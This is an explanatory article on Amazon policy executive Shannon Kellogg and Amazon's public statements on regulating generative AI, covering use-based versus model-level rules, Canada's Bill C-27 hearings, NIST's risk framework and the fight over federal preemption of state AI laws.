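# Shannon Kellogg and Amazon's public statements on how generative AI should be regulated

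## Who is Shannon Kellogg, and what has he himself said about AI rules?

Shannon Kellogg is a vice president of public policy at Amazon. He leads policy and government affairs across the Americas for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, and his staff's work includes artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, Amazon has publicly joined the debate over how governments should regulate generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other content on request. Broadly, the company wants rules based on how AI is used and how risky each use is, with national government taking the lead. It resists broad requirements on the models themselves.

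Kellogg has spoken at length about data centers and briefly about how companies should build AI responsibly. On record, he has said almost nothing about what the law should require of AI models. Most details of Amazon's position come from his colleagues.

### Career and role

Kellogg joined Amazon in October 2012 as the first public policy hire for AWS, according to *Shannon Kellogg*, his biography on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank in Washington. He sits on the foundation's board. At Amazon, he now manages staff who deal with federal, state and local government in the United States and with governments in Canada, Mexico, and Central and South America. They work on issues including AI, energy, government procurement, cybersecurity, data protection, export controls, data centers and workforce development.

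His background is in government relations and security policy. He spent nine years at the data storage company EMC (now part of Dell) and its security division RSA, first as director of information security policy and later as head of EMC's Washington office. Before that, he held policy posts at technology trade groups, including the Business Software Alliance, and until 1999 he was a program officer at the International Republican Institute, working mainly on the Middle East and North Africa. Much of his work at RSA, EMC and Amazon supported sales to governments, including advising company leaders on large procurement bids. His interview with theCUBE at an AWS conference, *Conversation has changed as AWS works with government customers to modernize IT* (2019), was part of that work and came before the generative AI boom.

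Kellogg is also vice chairman of the Data Center Coalition, the data center industry's trade group, and a board member of the American Council on Renewable Energy. He is a senior fellow at George Mason University's National Security Institute.

### What Amazon sells, and the terms of the debate

AWS rents out processing power, storage and networking from Amazon's data centers, which customers use over the internet instead of buying their own machines. Generative AI needs all three in very large amounts, and Amazon has built several other businesses on top of this one. It designs its own chips, including chips for AI, which customers use through the cloud (Amazon, 2026). Its Bedrock service gives AWS customers access to a range of AI models for building their own products.

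Amazon also makes models, both inside AWS and in a separate unit devoted to artificial general intelligence, partly to power its voice assistant Alexa, as Reuters reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). It is an investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and it uses AI in its own business. *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) describes an assistant for merchants on Amazon's marketplace that can monitor their stock, reorder goods and adjust prices within limits the merchant sets.

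A few terms help explain how laws would affect these businesses. A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can be used for many purposes; Amazon often calls it a "foundation model." A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at the time. The developer builds a model or system and makes it available, while the deployer uses it for a particular purpose. If a bank licenses a general-purpose model to sort loan applications, the firm that trained the model is the developer and the bank is the deployer.

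Lawmakers can regulate how an AI model is used or the model itself. Under a use-based rule, a bank that lets an AI system rank loan applicants might have to check the system for discrimination, whichever model it runs on. A shop that used the same model to write product descriptions would have no extra duties. A model-level rule applies regardless of use. It might require any company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing to test it for dangerous capabilities before release. The FRONTIER Act, which Fortune (2026) listed among bipartisan proposals in Congress for oversight of frontier AI systems, takes the model-level approach.

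Risk-based regulation means rules that are stricter when harm is more likely or more severe. Amazon generally uses the phrase together with use-based rules. For example, AWS's *Protecting Consumers and Promoting Innovation* treats singling out high-risk applications as a baseline for any regulation. But a model-level rule that applied only to the most capable models would also be risk-based in the ordinary sense.

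A horizontal law covers AI in every industry, while sectoral rules go industry by industry, usually through existing regulators. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidance but does not regulate companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems.

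Amazon has nearly every role that such rules could affect. A requirement to test models would apply to it directly as a developer, and the same requirement for another firm's model could delay a product that AWS wants to offer through Bedrock. As a supplier of computing, Amazon gains when developers train more and larger models, and it loses when a county refuses a data center. Use-based rules would also affect Amazon, since it deploys AI on a large scale in its own retail business. But they would put much of the burden on deployers, who in the cloud business are mostly Amazon's customers. The company's commercial interest therefore seems to match its stated position, though less closely than it would for a firm that only built models.

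### The Virginia interview

Kellogg's fullest statement on responsible AI is one answer in an interview with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP), the state's agency for attracting business. The written version is undated, but VEDP released the audio on 15 October 2024 as a nine-minute episode of its *Virginia Economic Review Podcast* (2024). The interviewer, Meghan Welch, asked mainly about data centers, training programs and Virginia's advantages as a location. Kellogg told her that cloud computing was "really foundational" to generative AI, and that most companies that needed large-scale, on-demand capacity for AI came to AWS. Welch then asked what best practices companies could follow to implement AI responsibly.

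He arranged his answer by the phases of a system's life:

- In design, a company should define the use case and the requirements, establish performance criteria, and explore how the system might affect users and other parties.
- In building, it should train and tune the system in repeated rounds, evaluate it carefully, and consider techniques to mitigate potential risks.
- In operation, it should have safeguards that continuously validate the system's performance, make use of feedback, and consider human oversight.

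Human oversight and control, he added, matter in every phase, as does a culture of responsible innovation.

Kellogg was advising companies, not proposing a law. He named no statute, agency, penalty or legal duty. He mentioned regulation once, in a list of things that builders and users of AI should consider, alongside diverse perspectives, training and education. He also did not say what should happen to a company that skipped any of the steps, as a regulation would.

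When Kellogg said in the answer that "having that risk-based approach is really, really important", he was describing how a development team looks for hazards in its own product and reduces them during the building phase. Amazon also asks legislators for a risk-based approach, so the remark could be mistaken for an endorsement of that policy. A person could think the team's work is essential and still favor strict model-level rules, or no new rules at all.

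The answer also follows company language closely. Amazon's *Our approach*, a standing page on its corporate site, promises tools to "design, build, and operate AI systems responsibly", the same three phases Kellogg names, in the same order. A 2023 Amazon article, published the week after the company signed voluntary AI commitments at the White House, already described responsible AI "throughout design, development, deployment, and operations". The interview is therefore good evidence that Kellogg presents Amazon's standard account of responsible AI, but weak evidence of any view particular to him.

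### The speech of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, Kellogg spoke at a conference on AI, cybersecurity and technology policy that the Lexington Institute, a think tank, held in the US House of Representatives. The transcript, *Remarks of Shannon Kellogg* (2026), shows that he spoke about data centers rather than rules for AI models, even though members of Congress were introducing bills on frontier AI that summer.

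Kellogg mainly argued against moratoriums, which are temporary bans on new data centers. He granted that calls for them reflect real concerns about affordability, growth and whether communities have a say. But he argued that moratoriums do not lower electricity bills, strengthen the grid or create jobs, and "simply delay the investments" that would. He added that communities already spend years examining each project through public meetings, environmental reviews and local hearings before construction starts.

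Kellogg said Amazon pays the full cost of the electricity it uses, in response to the complaint that data centers push up household bills. He cited $1.8 billion that the company spent in 2025 on grid equipment, network upgrades and water utility improvements. He also cited savings for other customers, including $2 billion over two decades in Mississippi and $1 billion over 15 years at a utility in northern Indiana. These savings are forecasts from a company that, by Kellogg's own figure, planned to spend $200 billion on infrastructure worldwide in 2026, most of it for AI. They support his claim that a data center can lower bills under the right agreement with a utility, but don't establish that data centers usually do so.

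Kellogg asked Congress for permitting reform, modernization of the grid, and "regulatory certainty". The surrounding sentences suggest that he meant certainty for energy projects, not a single federal AI law. He had just said that roughly 70% of US transmission lines are more than 25 years old and that energy transmission projects sit in multi-year backlogs. He wanted certainty in order to unlock private investment "in this really critical area, and other sectors". The words "and other sectors" could be read more broadly, but nothing else in the speech supports that reading. Kellogg did not mention testing, liability, transparency, state AI laws or any other rule for models. The host's summary, Lexington Institute's *Shannon Kellogg Remarks at Capitol Hill Tech Conference*, likewise covers jobs, tax revenue, electricity and water.

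Kellogg cited AI in the speech as the reason to build, telling the audience that "Energy leadership equals AI leadership". Amazon had made the same connection a year earlier when it welcomed the White House's AI Action Plan, writing that the country had to prioritize energy and infrastructure for data centers to keep its lead. Kellogg is a principal voice for the company, with a clear position, on the part of AI policy that concerns land, power and permits.

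### Other appearances, and an unsigned article

The rest of his public record looks similar. The National Security Institute lists fourteen of his media items from June 2023 to July 2026, and nearly all are about data centers, their energy supply or Amazon's gifts to the communities around them. The exceptions include an August 2024 interview with the Magnolia Tribune, a Mississippi news site, and a June 2024 item on the public cloud, AI and the economy in Argentina. In September 2024, the Brazilian outlet IT Section (2024) quoted him on the benefits of an AWS investment of R$10 billion in Brazil.

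Kellogg's most likely occasion to discuss AI law was a panel at CES, the consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas, in January 2026. CES's *Shannon Kellogg* lists him in a session called "AI and the Next Era of Innovation", with a one-line description of topics ranging from governance to global competition. The listing includes none of the panelists' remarks. His other scheduled session, a day later, was about power grids and data centers.

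In a 2024 article on American leadership in AI regulation, Amazon argued for a federal approach that works sector by sector. The article directly addresses how AI should be regulated, and its subject is within Kellogg's remit, but the stored copy has no byline and several searches found no page that names him as its author. It is evidence of Amazon's position in 2024, but there is no good reason to credit Kellogg with its wording.

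### What his team's statements can tell about him

Specialists do much of AWS's work on AI law. Olivia Igbokwe-Curry, who leads its congressional and political affairs, focuses on AI, according to Meridian's *Olivia Igbokwe-Curry*. Erin McKinney, a policy counsel for state, local and education matters, works on AI legislation, according to IAPP's *Erin McKinney*. Nicole Foster, AWS's director for global AI and Canada public policy, testified to Canadian legislators in February 2024. At least part of their work falls within the responsibilities listed in Kellogg's biography, but the biography does not show who reports to whom.

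This suggests that Kellogg is responsible for much of what AWS tells governments in the Americas about AI, and that he is unlikely to contradict it in public. He may not have written those statements, though, and he may not agree with every part of them or emphasize the same points as his colleagues. Amazon's representatives have talked about regulation in different ways. Foster told the legislators, "I don't think we're arguing for no regulation", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca (2024). Sixteen months later, Steve Schmidt, the chief security officer of Amazon and AWS, who works outside the policy team, said that regulation of any kind "tends to retard progress", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Security Chief Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation* (2025). He preferred to let industry work out the right standards. Kellogg's recorded remarks do not show whether his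 view is closer to Foster's or to Schmidt's.

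## What does Amazon mean by regulating uses according to risk?

Nicole Foster of AWS gave Amazon's fullest explanation on 7 February 2024, when she testified to the Canadian House of Commons industry committee, which was studying a bill to regulate AI (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 109*, 2024). Google, Meta and Microsoft also sent witnesses.

Foster said the harm an AI system can do depends on what it is used for, so the same technology can be trivial in one setting and dangerous in another. Hiring, for example, often appears on lists of high-risk uses. An employer who interviews a candidate by video call is using AI, because the software detects a face and may blur the background, but Foster did not think that made the call high-risk. Software that chose which candidates to interview would presumably count as high-risk.

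If risk depends on how a system is used, a law that treats every system alike places much of its burden on harmless ones. Foster said some risk assessments cost millions of dollars, and that a very high-risk system would probably also need an outside audit. She did not want companies, especially small ones, to bear those costs without good reason. On this view, the law should impose duties on particular high-risk uses. Asked where to draw the line, she said she would start with "a meaningful decision that may impact an individual's human rights or health and safety". Even above that line, she would not regulate every system the same way.

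Foster also wanted the law to divide duties between developers and deployers. A developer can explain what a model is suited to, and she said AWS does this for the models it offers. But customers have to test a model with their own data to find out whether it works for their purpose. She made this point in reply to Jean-Denis Garon, a Bloc Québécois MP, who had raised the idea of a federal registry in which companies would list their generative models and their plans for reducing risk. She said a registry would not be an effective way to find out whether a model suited a given use.

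### What the Canadian bill would have done

Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022, contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act alongside a new consumer privacy law. The original text put duties on "high-impact" systems but left the meaning of that term to later regulations. In November 2023, François-Philippe Champagne, the minister in charge of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, sent the committee amendments that supplied a definition. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into one of seven classes:

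- decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal
- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and with what priority
- the use of biometric data to identify people, or to assess their behavior or state of mind
- moderating or ranking content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services, except for medical devices that other law already covers
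- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
- helping police and other peace officers to enforce the law

A separate category covered general-purpose systems, which are designed for many fields and purposes, including ones nobody had in mind during development. Before release, the maker would have to assess the harm that any reasonably foreseeable use could cause, take measures against it and test whether they worked. The maker would also have to describe the system's limits and risks in plain language and have a qualified third party check its compliance. These duties would apply however a particular customer used the system.

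The high-impact part of the bill was already a use-based rule, the kind Amazon says it wants, but Foster complained that its definition was too ambiguous and covered too many harmless uses. The general-purpose part was close to a model-level rule. Foster did not reject it outright, but she said the law should separate high-risk from low-risk contexts for general-purpose systems too. Taken literally, that would leave little reason for a separate general-purpose category, which was meant to cover systems before anyone knew all their uses.

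She also objected to the criminal penalties, which she said could have "a particularly chilling effect on innovation", especially if the drafting was unclear. When Brad Vis, a Conservative MP, asked her about fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, she said she knew of no jurisdiction with penalties so stringent. According to the Library of Parliament's legislative summary, the bill as introduced had two levels of offense. A company that broke the act's ordinary requirements faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater, but could defend itself by showing due diligence. The 5% ceiling, and prison terms of up to five years less a day for individuals, applied to more serious conduct, such as using personal information that the offender knew or believed came from a crime, or causing serious harm by releasing a system while knowing of the danger or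 being reckless about it.

A company that misjudged which category its product belonged to therefore had little reason to fear the 5% fine. Foster's concern is stronger for the lower level, where a company could commit an offense by misreading a vague definition. The EU's AI Act, then close to adoption, also allows large fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices. Criminal prosecution was more unusual. Microsoft's witness, Amanda Craig, said no other country in the OECD had proposed it.

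### The traffic ticket and the clam sorter

Foster gave the seventh class as an example of one that was too broad. It covered AI that helps a peace officer enforce the law, which includes writing traffic tickets. She asked whether a system would still be high-impact if it only autocorrected the officer's text.

Under the wording of the amendments, whether autocorrect is covered depends on the product. Autocorrect on an ordinary phone is not intended for policing, so it probably would not be covered. Autocorrect that a company built into ticketing software for police probably would be. The minister's guide to the amendments partly addresses this problem by stating that duties would scale with risk and that a low-risk use within a class would need only "minimal mitigation effort". But the company would still have had to assess the system's possible impacts, prepare an operating manual and keep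 records. Foster had therefore found a real flaw in the drafting, though it might not have cost companies much.

A narrower use-based rule would depend on what the tool helps to decide. Correcting the spelling of a street decides nothing about the driver, so the maker would have no special duties. If the same language model recommended which offense to charge, it would affect someone's rights, and duties would apply. This distinction is imperfect, since autocorrect that changes a surname could send a ticket to the wrong person, but drivers can already contest a ticket, which seems a sufficient remedy.

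Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP from Nova Scotia, raised the example of the clam sorter. A seafood company in his district was using AI to tell surf clams from scallops and to work out which way each should face before it entered the shucking machine. Perkins feared that the system would count as general-purpose if other companies bought it.

The amendments do not seem to support that reading. To count as general-purpose, a system had to be designed for many fields and purposes, but a clam sorter has one purpose, even if many processors buy it. Sorting shellfish also does not fall into any of the seven high-impact classes. The bill might still have affected the company indirectly if the sorter relied on a general image-recognition system, because the maker of that system would have had duties and might have passed on the cost of meeting them.

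Foster answered that computer vision can serve low-risk or high-risk purposes and that the law should treat them differently, but she did not say whether Perkins had read the bill correctly. A use-based rule would impose no AI-specific duties on the clam sorter, because its most likely failure is a badly shucked clam. It would impose heavy duties on the same kind of technology if police used it to identify people in a crowd. This example suits Amazon's argument better than the autocorrect does, because a regulator who examined only the vision model could not tell which of these uses it would be put to.

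### "A bit of a fool's errand"

Late in the hearing, Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal MP, asked whether the bill needed a threshold for harm. Meta and Google said yes. Foster questioned the bill's whole design. She said that trying to manage risk in one horizontal law "is a bit of a fool's errand", because how to manage it depends so much on the data, the population and the people using the system.

She wanted Health Canada to handle AI in health care and the financial regulator to handle AI in banking, because they already understand risk in those fields. Parliament could pass "a backstop piece of legislation" later to fill the gaps, an approach she said the United Kingdom was considering. She favored amending existing law to address urgent problems, for instance by making clear that the ban on sharing intimate images without consent covers AI-generated ones.

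This goes further than Foster's argument about context, because a horizontal law can also regulate by use, as the bill's seven classes show. Some uses also cut across industries. Banks, hospitals and seafood companies all hire people, and no industry regulator is the obvious one to oversee hiring software. Foster's examples, health care and finance, are the easy cases for a sectoral approach because both already have strong regulators.

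The MPs also had objections. Turnbull doubted that legislators could predict every use of AI, and said he was sure the companies could not either. Meta's Rachel Curran suggested combining a general threshold of material harm with a list of uses that particularly worried Parliament. Garon had noted that six statutes, plus rules on advertising to children, came up during the hearing as laws that might need to change. He thought so much legislative work would produce no regulation at all, and asked each company to list every law it wanted to amend. Foster called this "a significant undertaking".

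That was an awkward answer, because amending the laws would take much more work than listing them. But Foster said that some existing laws are neutral about technology and might need no amendment, and that regulators could act sooner than Parliament could pass the bill and write the regulations under it.

### Risks that do not yet exist

Apparently on the same day, David Zapolsky, Amazon's senior vice president of global public policy and general counsel, made a related argument at a summit held by the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. According to TechTarget's *Amazon weighs in on AI regulation*, he wanted policymakers to identify the uses that worried them, spell out "what's the bad thing you're trying to stop", and work backward to the rules. Like Foster, he counted decisions about health, safety and civil rights as high-risk. But he called it "particularly fraught"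 to regulate something that people do not understand and that does not really exist yet, since the rules could block uses that would save lives.

Working backward is a sensible way to deal with harms that people can already describe. For other harms, the rule comes after the damage. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, made this point at the same summit, saying that with Congress unable to agree, she expected that "bad actors will tell us more of what we need to be worried about". Waiting for the damage may be tolerable with a discriminatory lending tool, because a regulator can order the lender to stop and to compensate its customers. It is less tolerable when the harm is very large or irreversible, and Zapolsky's reported remarks include no way to tell such cases apart in advance.

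At AWS's re:Invent 2025 conference, Sasha Rubel, whom ITPro's *Responsibility and innovation are not opposites* describes as the company's head of public AI policy, compared the regulation of generative AI with Britain's "red flag" law for early cars. The law limited them to 2 mph in towns and 4 mph in the country, and required a crew of three, one of whom walked ahead with a red flag. She argued that a government that tries to guard against "every single possible misuse" of a technology misses out on its benefits.

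The comparison is most useful as a warning about timing. Parliament passed the law in 1865 for heavy steam engines, about twenty years before the first practical petrol cars. The same rules then applied to lighter machines that the drafters had never seen. Detailed rules written for today's AI models could fit later ones just as badly, which supports Zapolsky's point.

The comparison with cars works less well as an argument for regulating uses alone. The red flag law already varied with context, since it set a lower speed limit where more people were about. Its problem was that it was far too strict. Governments now license drivers and set speed limits, but they also require manufacturers to meet standards for brakes, lights and crash protection before selling a car, wherever the buyer plans to drive it. Even a careful driver can't make up for badly designed brakes. The history of the car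 is therefore a reasonable precedent for regulating both a technology and its uses.

Rubel also cited a survey by Strand Partners for AWS, in which 68% of organizations in the EU did not understand their obligations under the EU's AI Act. That is a lot of confusion, even allowing for AWS's interest in the result. But much of the act sorts systems by use, and most organizations in a general business survey are likely to be deployers. The finding may reflect the difficulty of complying with use-based rules as much as it reflects duties on models.

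### Why the minister wanted duties on general-purpose systems

Champagne's guide gave reasons for regulating these systems before anyone knew their final uses. One was that a system used by very many people can affect a whole society. The guide's main example was synthetic media that people cannot tell from the real thing, which can spread disinformation and damage democratic institutions. Another reason was that the systems are versatile and companies encourage users to find creative and unexpected uses for them, so safeguards against the harms the companies anticipated may not be enough. The amendments therefore required operators to keep assessing risks after release and to report serious incidents.

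Both reasons point to a gap in Foster's approach. A use-based rule depends on a deployer who can assess the use and answer for it, and someone who asks a public chatbot for a fake recording of a politician won't assess the risk first. Foster proposed punishing the misuse and making AI-generated content easier to detect. She said AWS had promised at the White House in July 2023 to develop watermarking, and had released a tool by that November. But the developer builds in a watermark regardless of what the customer plans to do with the output. The amendments would have required "best efforts" toward the same end. So on synthetic media, Amazon already accepted that the developer should act regardless of use, and the open question was whether the law should require it.

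Deployers also cannot repair some flaws in the models they use. Suppose a bank licenses a model that scores applicants from some neighborhoods too low because it was trained on skewed data. If the bank tests the model on its own applicants, as Foster recommended, it may well find the problem. It can then add checks or choose another model, but it usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. If a hundred banks use the same model, each must find the flaw separately, and some will miss it.

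The amendments dealt with this by placing duties further up the supply chain. Anyone supplying a machine learning model for use in a high-impact system would first have had to take measures concerning its training data and the risk of biased output, and would also have had to provide a "model card" describing it. The company selling the finished system would have had to make sure the supplier had done so. Because a high-risk use triggered these duties for the developer, the objection is strong against a law that leaves deployers to manage the risks alone, but not against every use-based law. Foster asked for clear roles for both developers and deployers, and did not propose to exempt developers.

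It is less clear that a use-based law can handle a model whose capabilities are dangerous in themselves. Turnbull said that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had warned the committee earlier that week about fast-growing risks, and asked whether Parliament needed to move quickly. Foster replied that some of the existential risk was "very theoretical" and that AWS was concentrating on real risks in how people deploy AI today. She doubted that the law would change AWS's approach to responsible AI much, though it might divert resources toward compliance. But no deployer's assessment will protect against a user who sets out to do harm, and the safety testing that Foster said AWS was working on is mostly the developer's job.

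### What became of the bill

The bill died in 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, as Mach (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*. Its duties never took effect, so we don't know whether they would have been as costly as Foster feared or as proportionate as Champagne promised.

On 4 June 2026 his successor, Mark Carney, launched a five-year strategy called AI for All. The strategy document, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026), calls for "modern privacy and online safety laws". The government also plans legislation on chatbot safety and surveillance pricing (Karadeglija, *New federal AI strategy looks to close 'adoption gap,' build public trust*, 2026). It has not announced a new omnibus AI law, according to the law firm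 Fasken (*Canada's National AI Strategy*, 2026), and another firm, Miller Thomson, thinks the 2022 act is unlikely to return. A privacy and consumer data bill, C-36, has had its first reading (AI Governance Tracker, *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*).

This is much closer to what Foster asked for than to what Champagne proposed, though that does not show that Amazon caused it. Many in Canada's technology industry had criticized the old bill, and the lawyers Mach interviewed thought the government was anxious not to drive AI companies away. One of them, Max Jarvie, said the strategy included little about how companies should develop AI responsibly. He believed the government had left that gap deliberately, and that it would have to deal with harms after they occur as a result.

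Three days before the launch, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman told the same Commons committee that Bill C-27 had tried to regulate the technology instead of its uses (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 041*, 2026). He favored a decentralized model like Britain's, much as Foster had. But he made an exception for increasingly autonomous frontier systems that could cause catastrophes, and for AI that controls critical infrastructure, where he thought caution was warranted. Foster's plan also included a law to fill the gaps left by sector regulators, but Canada has not announced such a law.

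## Who does Amazon think should write the rules?

Foster wanted Canada's health and banking regulators to handle AI in their own fields. Those regulators would still need to know what careful work on an AI system involves, and a federal country has to decide which level of government is in charge. On these questions, Amazon's representatives have pointed at different times to standards bodies, the US federal government and industry.

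### How NIST's framework works

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after two public drafts. It sorts the work of managing risk into four functions:

- Govern: the organization sets its policies and decides who is responsible for what.
- Map: it works out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- Measure: it tests the system for those harms and tracks the results.
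- Manage: it decides which risks to deal with first, acts on them and keeps watching after release.

Suppose a bank wants AI to screen loan applicants. Mapping should show the bank that applicants can be harmed even though they never use the system. Measuring might show that the system wrongly rejects one group more often than another. The bank would then have to fix the system, limit its use or drop it. Good governance would require that somebody have the authority to drop it.

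The framework doesn't define how large a gap between groups is too large. The bank decides that itself, and because the framework is voluntary, nobody checks the decision or punishes a bad one.

NIST added a companion document for generative AI, called a profile, in July 2024. It applies the same four functions to twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confidently stated falsehoods and help with making weapons. NIST's list of comments on the draft includes one from Amazon.

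### What Amazon has asked agencies for

Amazon wanted something like this framework before it existed. In a letter to NIST, Amazon (2019) asked for a standards framework that was "both voluntary and customizable", modeled on the agency's Cybersecurity Framework. The company wrote that NIST should describe best practices instead of setting technical standards, and should do more in international standards bodies, where countries with other values were increasingly active. It also asked for better AI benchmarks and advised NIST to run its tests on commercial cloud infrastructure, which Amazon sells.

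In 2022, Amazon Web Services proposed line-by-line changes to the second draft of NIST's framework. Several would have moved the text toward Amazon's view that risk depends on use. AWS wanted NIST to say that the cost of measuring reliability or explainability might not be warranted for low-risk uses. It also proposed giving the deployer "the responsibility to create a trustworthy AI system" for its particular use, but kept a passage about the joint responsibility of everyone involved. The submission included a table matching the framework's functions to clauses of an international standard on AI risk, so that a company following one would not have to start over to follow the other.

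AWS also asked NIST to delete a statement that AI can spread bias at a speed and scale far beyond traditional discrimination. It called the language alarmist and said the claim was debatable, given humanity's long history of discrimination. NIST softened the statement in its final text but still warned that AI systems can increase the speed and scale of biases.

The company's submissions to the White House are broader. In February 2025, the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* reports that Amazon asked for faster approval of nuclear power and transmission projects, practical AI training for workers, more use of AI and the cloud by federal agencies, and international standards that would make different countries' rules compatible. Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown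 University student's study of AI lobbying, reports that Amazon also wanted federal support to "advance the science behind capability evaluations, for national security risks". Those evaluations test what a model can do, whatever its use, so this request is closer to model-level oversight than most of what Amazon says. But Amazon was asking the government to help develop the tests, not to require them.

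Dinesh argues that the finished plan closely followed the companies' requests on evaluations because agencies have to consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies when an agency makes binding regulations, and the plan was not a binding regulation. Several companies asked for the same things, and the administration may have wanted them anyway.

In a separate letter to the White House science office about the government's AI research plan, Amazon supported strong federal involvement in standards, according to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships in the National AI Strategy* (2025). Amazon argued that cooperation between government and industry produces standards that are "both practical and balanced".

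Later that year, the science office held a consultation on which regulations were holding AI back. Richards (2025) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce, strongly supporting the Action Plan. It is unclear whether Amazon sent its own reply to this consultation or to a 2023 one on AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy.

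### The consortium that lost the word "safety"

In February 2024, Amazon joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST had set up to involve companies and researchers in the work of its new safety institute. Amazon promised $5 million in computing credits to help the institute develop ways for organizations to evaluate the safety of their foundation models. Amazon was particularly interested in methods for very large models and in better testing before deployment. It also said that NIST does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium, so companies that helped develop the tests would not necessarily have their own products tested.

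In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Action Plan, published the next month, refers to the "NIST AI Consortium" and gives it much the same task that Amazon had described, developing a new science of measurement. The plan also calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework.

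The technical work can continue under a new name, and Amazon's interest in testing methods did not depend on the word "safety". But the episode shows a weakness in relying on NIST. Its framework is meant to be a consensus of experts, yet a new administration can order changes to which harms it mentions. A company that has adopted the framework voluntarily can keep checking for those harms or stop.

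### The case for federal leadership

In the unsigned 2024 article on American leadership, Amazon presented sectoral, risk-based federal rules as the way to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations". It noted that state legislatures had introduced hundreds of AI bills that year. It also thought the United States should promote this model abroad with Japan, the United Kingdom and Australia, which it described as taking a similar approach, and offer trading partners an alternative to "one-size-fits-all" regulation.

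The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable. A company that sells hiring software in all fifty states could face fifty definitions of a high-risk system, each with its own paperwork, and a small company would find complying harder than Amazon would. Software also crosses state lines more easily than most products do.

However, a sectoral approach also creates a patchwork. Bank, health and employment regulators could each define bias or adequate testing differently, and a general-purpose model serves customers in all of those industries. Amazon seems to accept this variety because it thinks lending and medicine carry different risks. That reasoning does not justify different rules in Ohio and Oregon, where a lending tool poses about the same risks. But states can act faster than Congress, which has found it very hard to agree on AI legislation, and without state laws there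 may be no AI-specific rules at all.

### Preemption in 2025 and 2026

Amazon went further in its 2025 comment on the Action Plan. According to Dinesh, the company explicitly called for federal preemption and described the burden of diverging standards as a "substantial risk" for businesses. This appears to be Amazon's clearest statement on the subject.

That spring, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. It exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI and laws that imposed no substantive requirements on AI systems, as PYMNTS's *Amazon Executive Says Government Regulation of AI Could Limit Progress* explains. The Senate's version would instead have denied federal broadband money to states that enforced such rules.

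The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pushing for the 10-year ban on state AI regulation. According to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon, and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI*, which summarized the report, the trade group INCOMPAS was lobbying on its members' behalf, and none of the four companies would comment. Chip Pickering, the group's chief executive, called the ban "the right policy at the right time for American leadership". AWS had joined the group's AI subgroup earlier that year, according to Harici's *Big Tech lobbies for a 10-year ban on state-level AI regulations*. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the ban from the bill.

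Amazon's membership makes it likely that the company at least tolerated the campaign, but doesn't establish that it wanted a ten-year ban. The ban would have removed state rules without the federal replacement that ordinary preemption provides, and Amazon asks for federal rules in its published statements.

A coalition's position can be a poor predictor of a member's. For example, AI Progress (2025), a coalition mainly concerned with copyright, told the White House to resist "undue regulatory burdens" on AI developers at both federal and state level. Its members included Amazon and Anthropic. Yet Anthropic publicly opposed the ten-year ban, calling it "too blunt an instrument" in its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*.

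Amazon's next public statement, which welcomed the Action Plan in July 2025, was milder than its March comment. It said Amazon worked "at the state and federal level to establish consistent standards" and did not mention preemption, even though the plan linked federal funding to how heavily states regulate AI. Amazon probably saw no advantage in criticizing states in a press statement, since it sells cloud services to their governments and needs their permission to build data centers, though it may instead have softened its view. Meanwhile, Chamber of Progress, another trade group that includes Amazon, continued to argue against state AI laws, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

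State rules can be consistent without federal preemption if they all rely on the same standard. A Texas law passed in 2025 gives companies a defense if they substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile. If other states copied it, a company could follow one document in all of them. That would address much of Amazon's complaint about conflicting rules, though not a complaint that the rules are too strict.

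President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating it anyway, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has fought every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the warning. In November 2026, it was still arguing that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). If EPIC is right, only Congress can give Amazon what it asked for.

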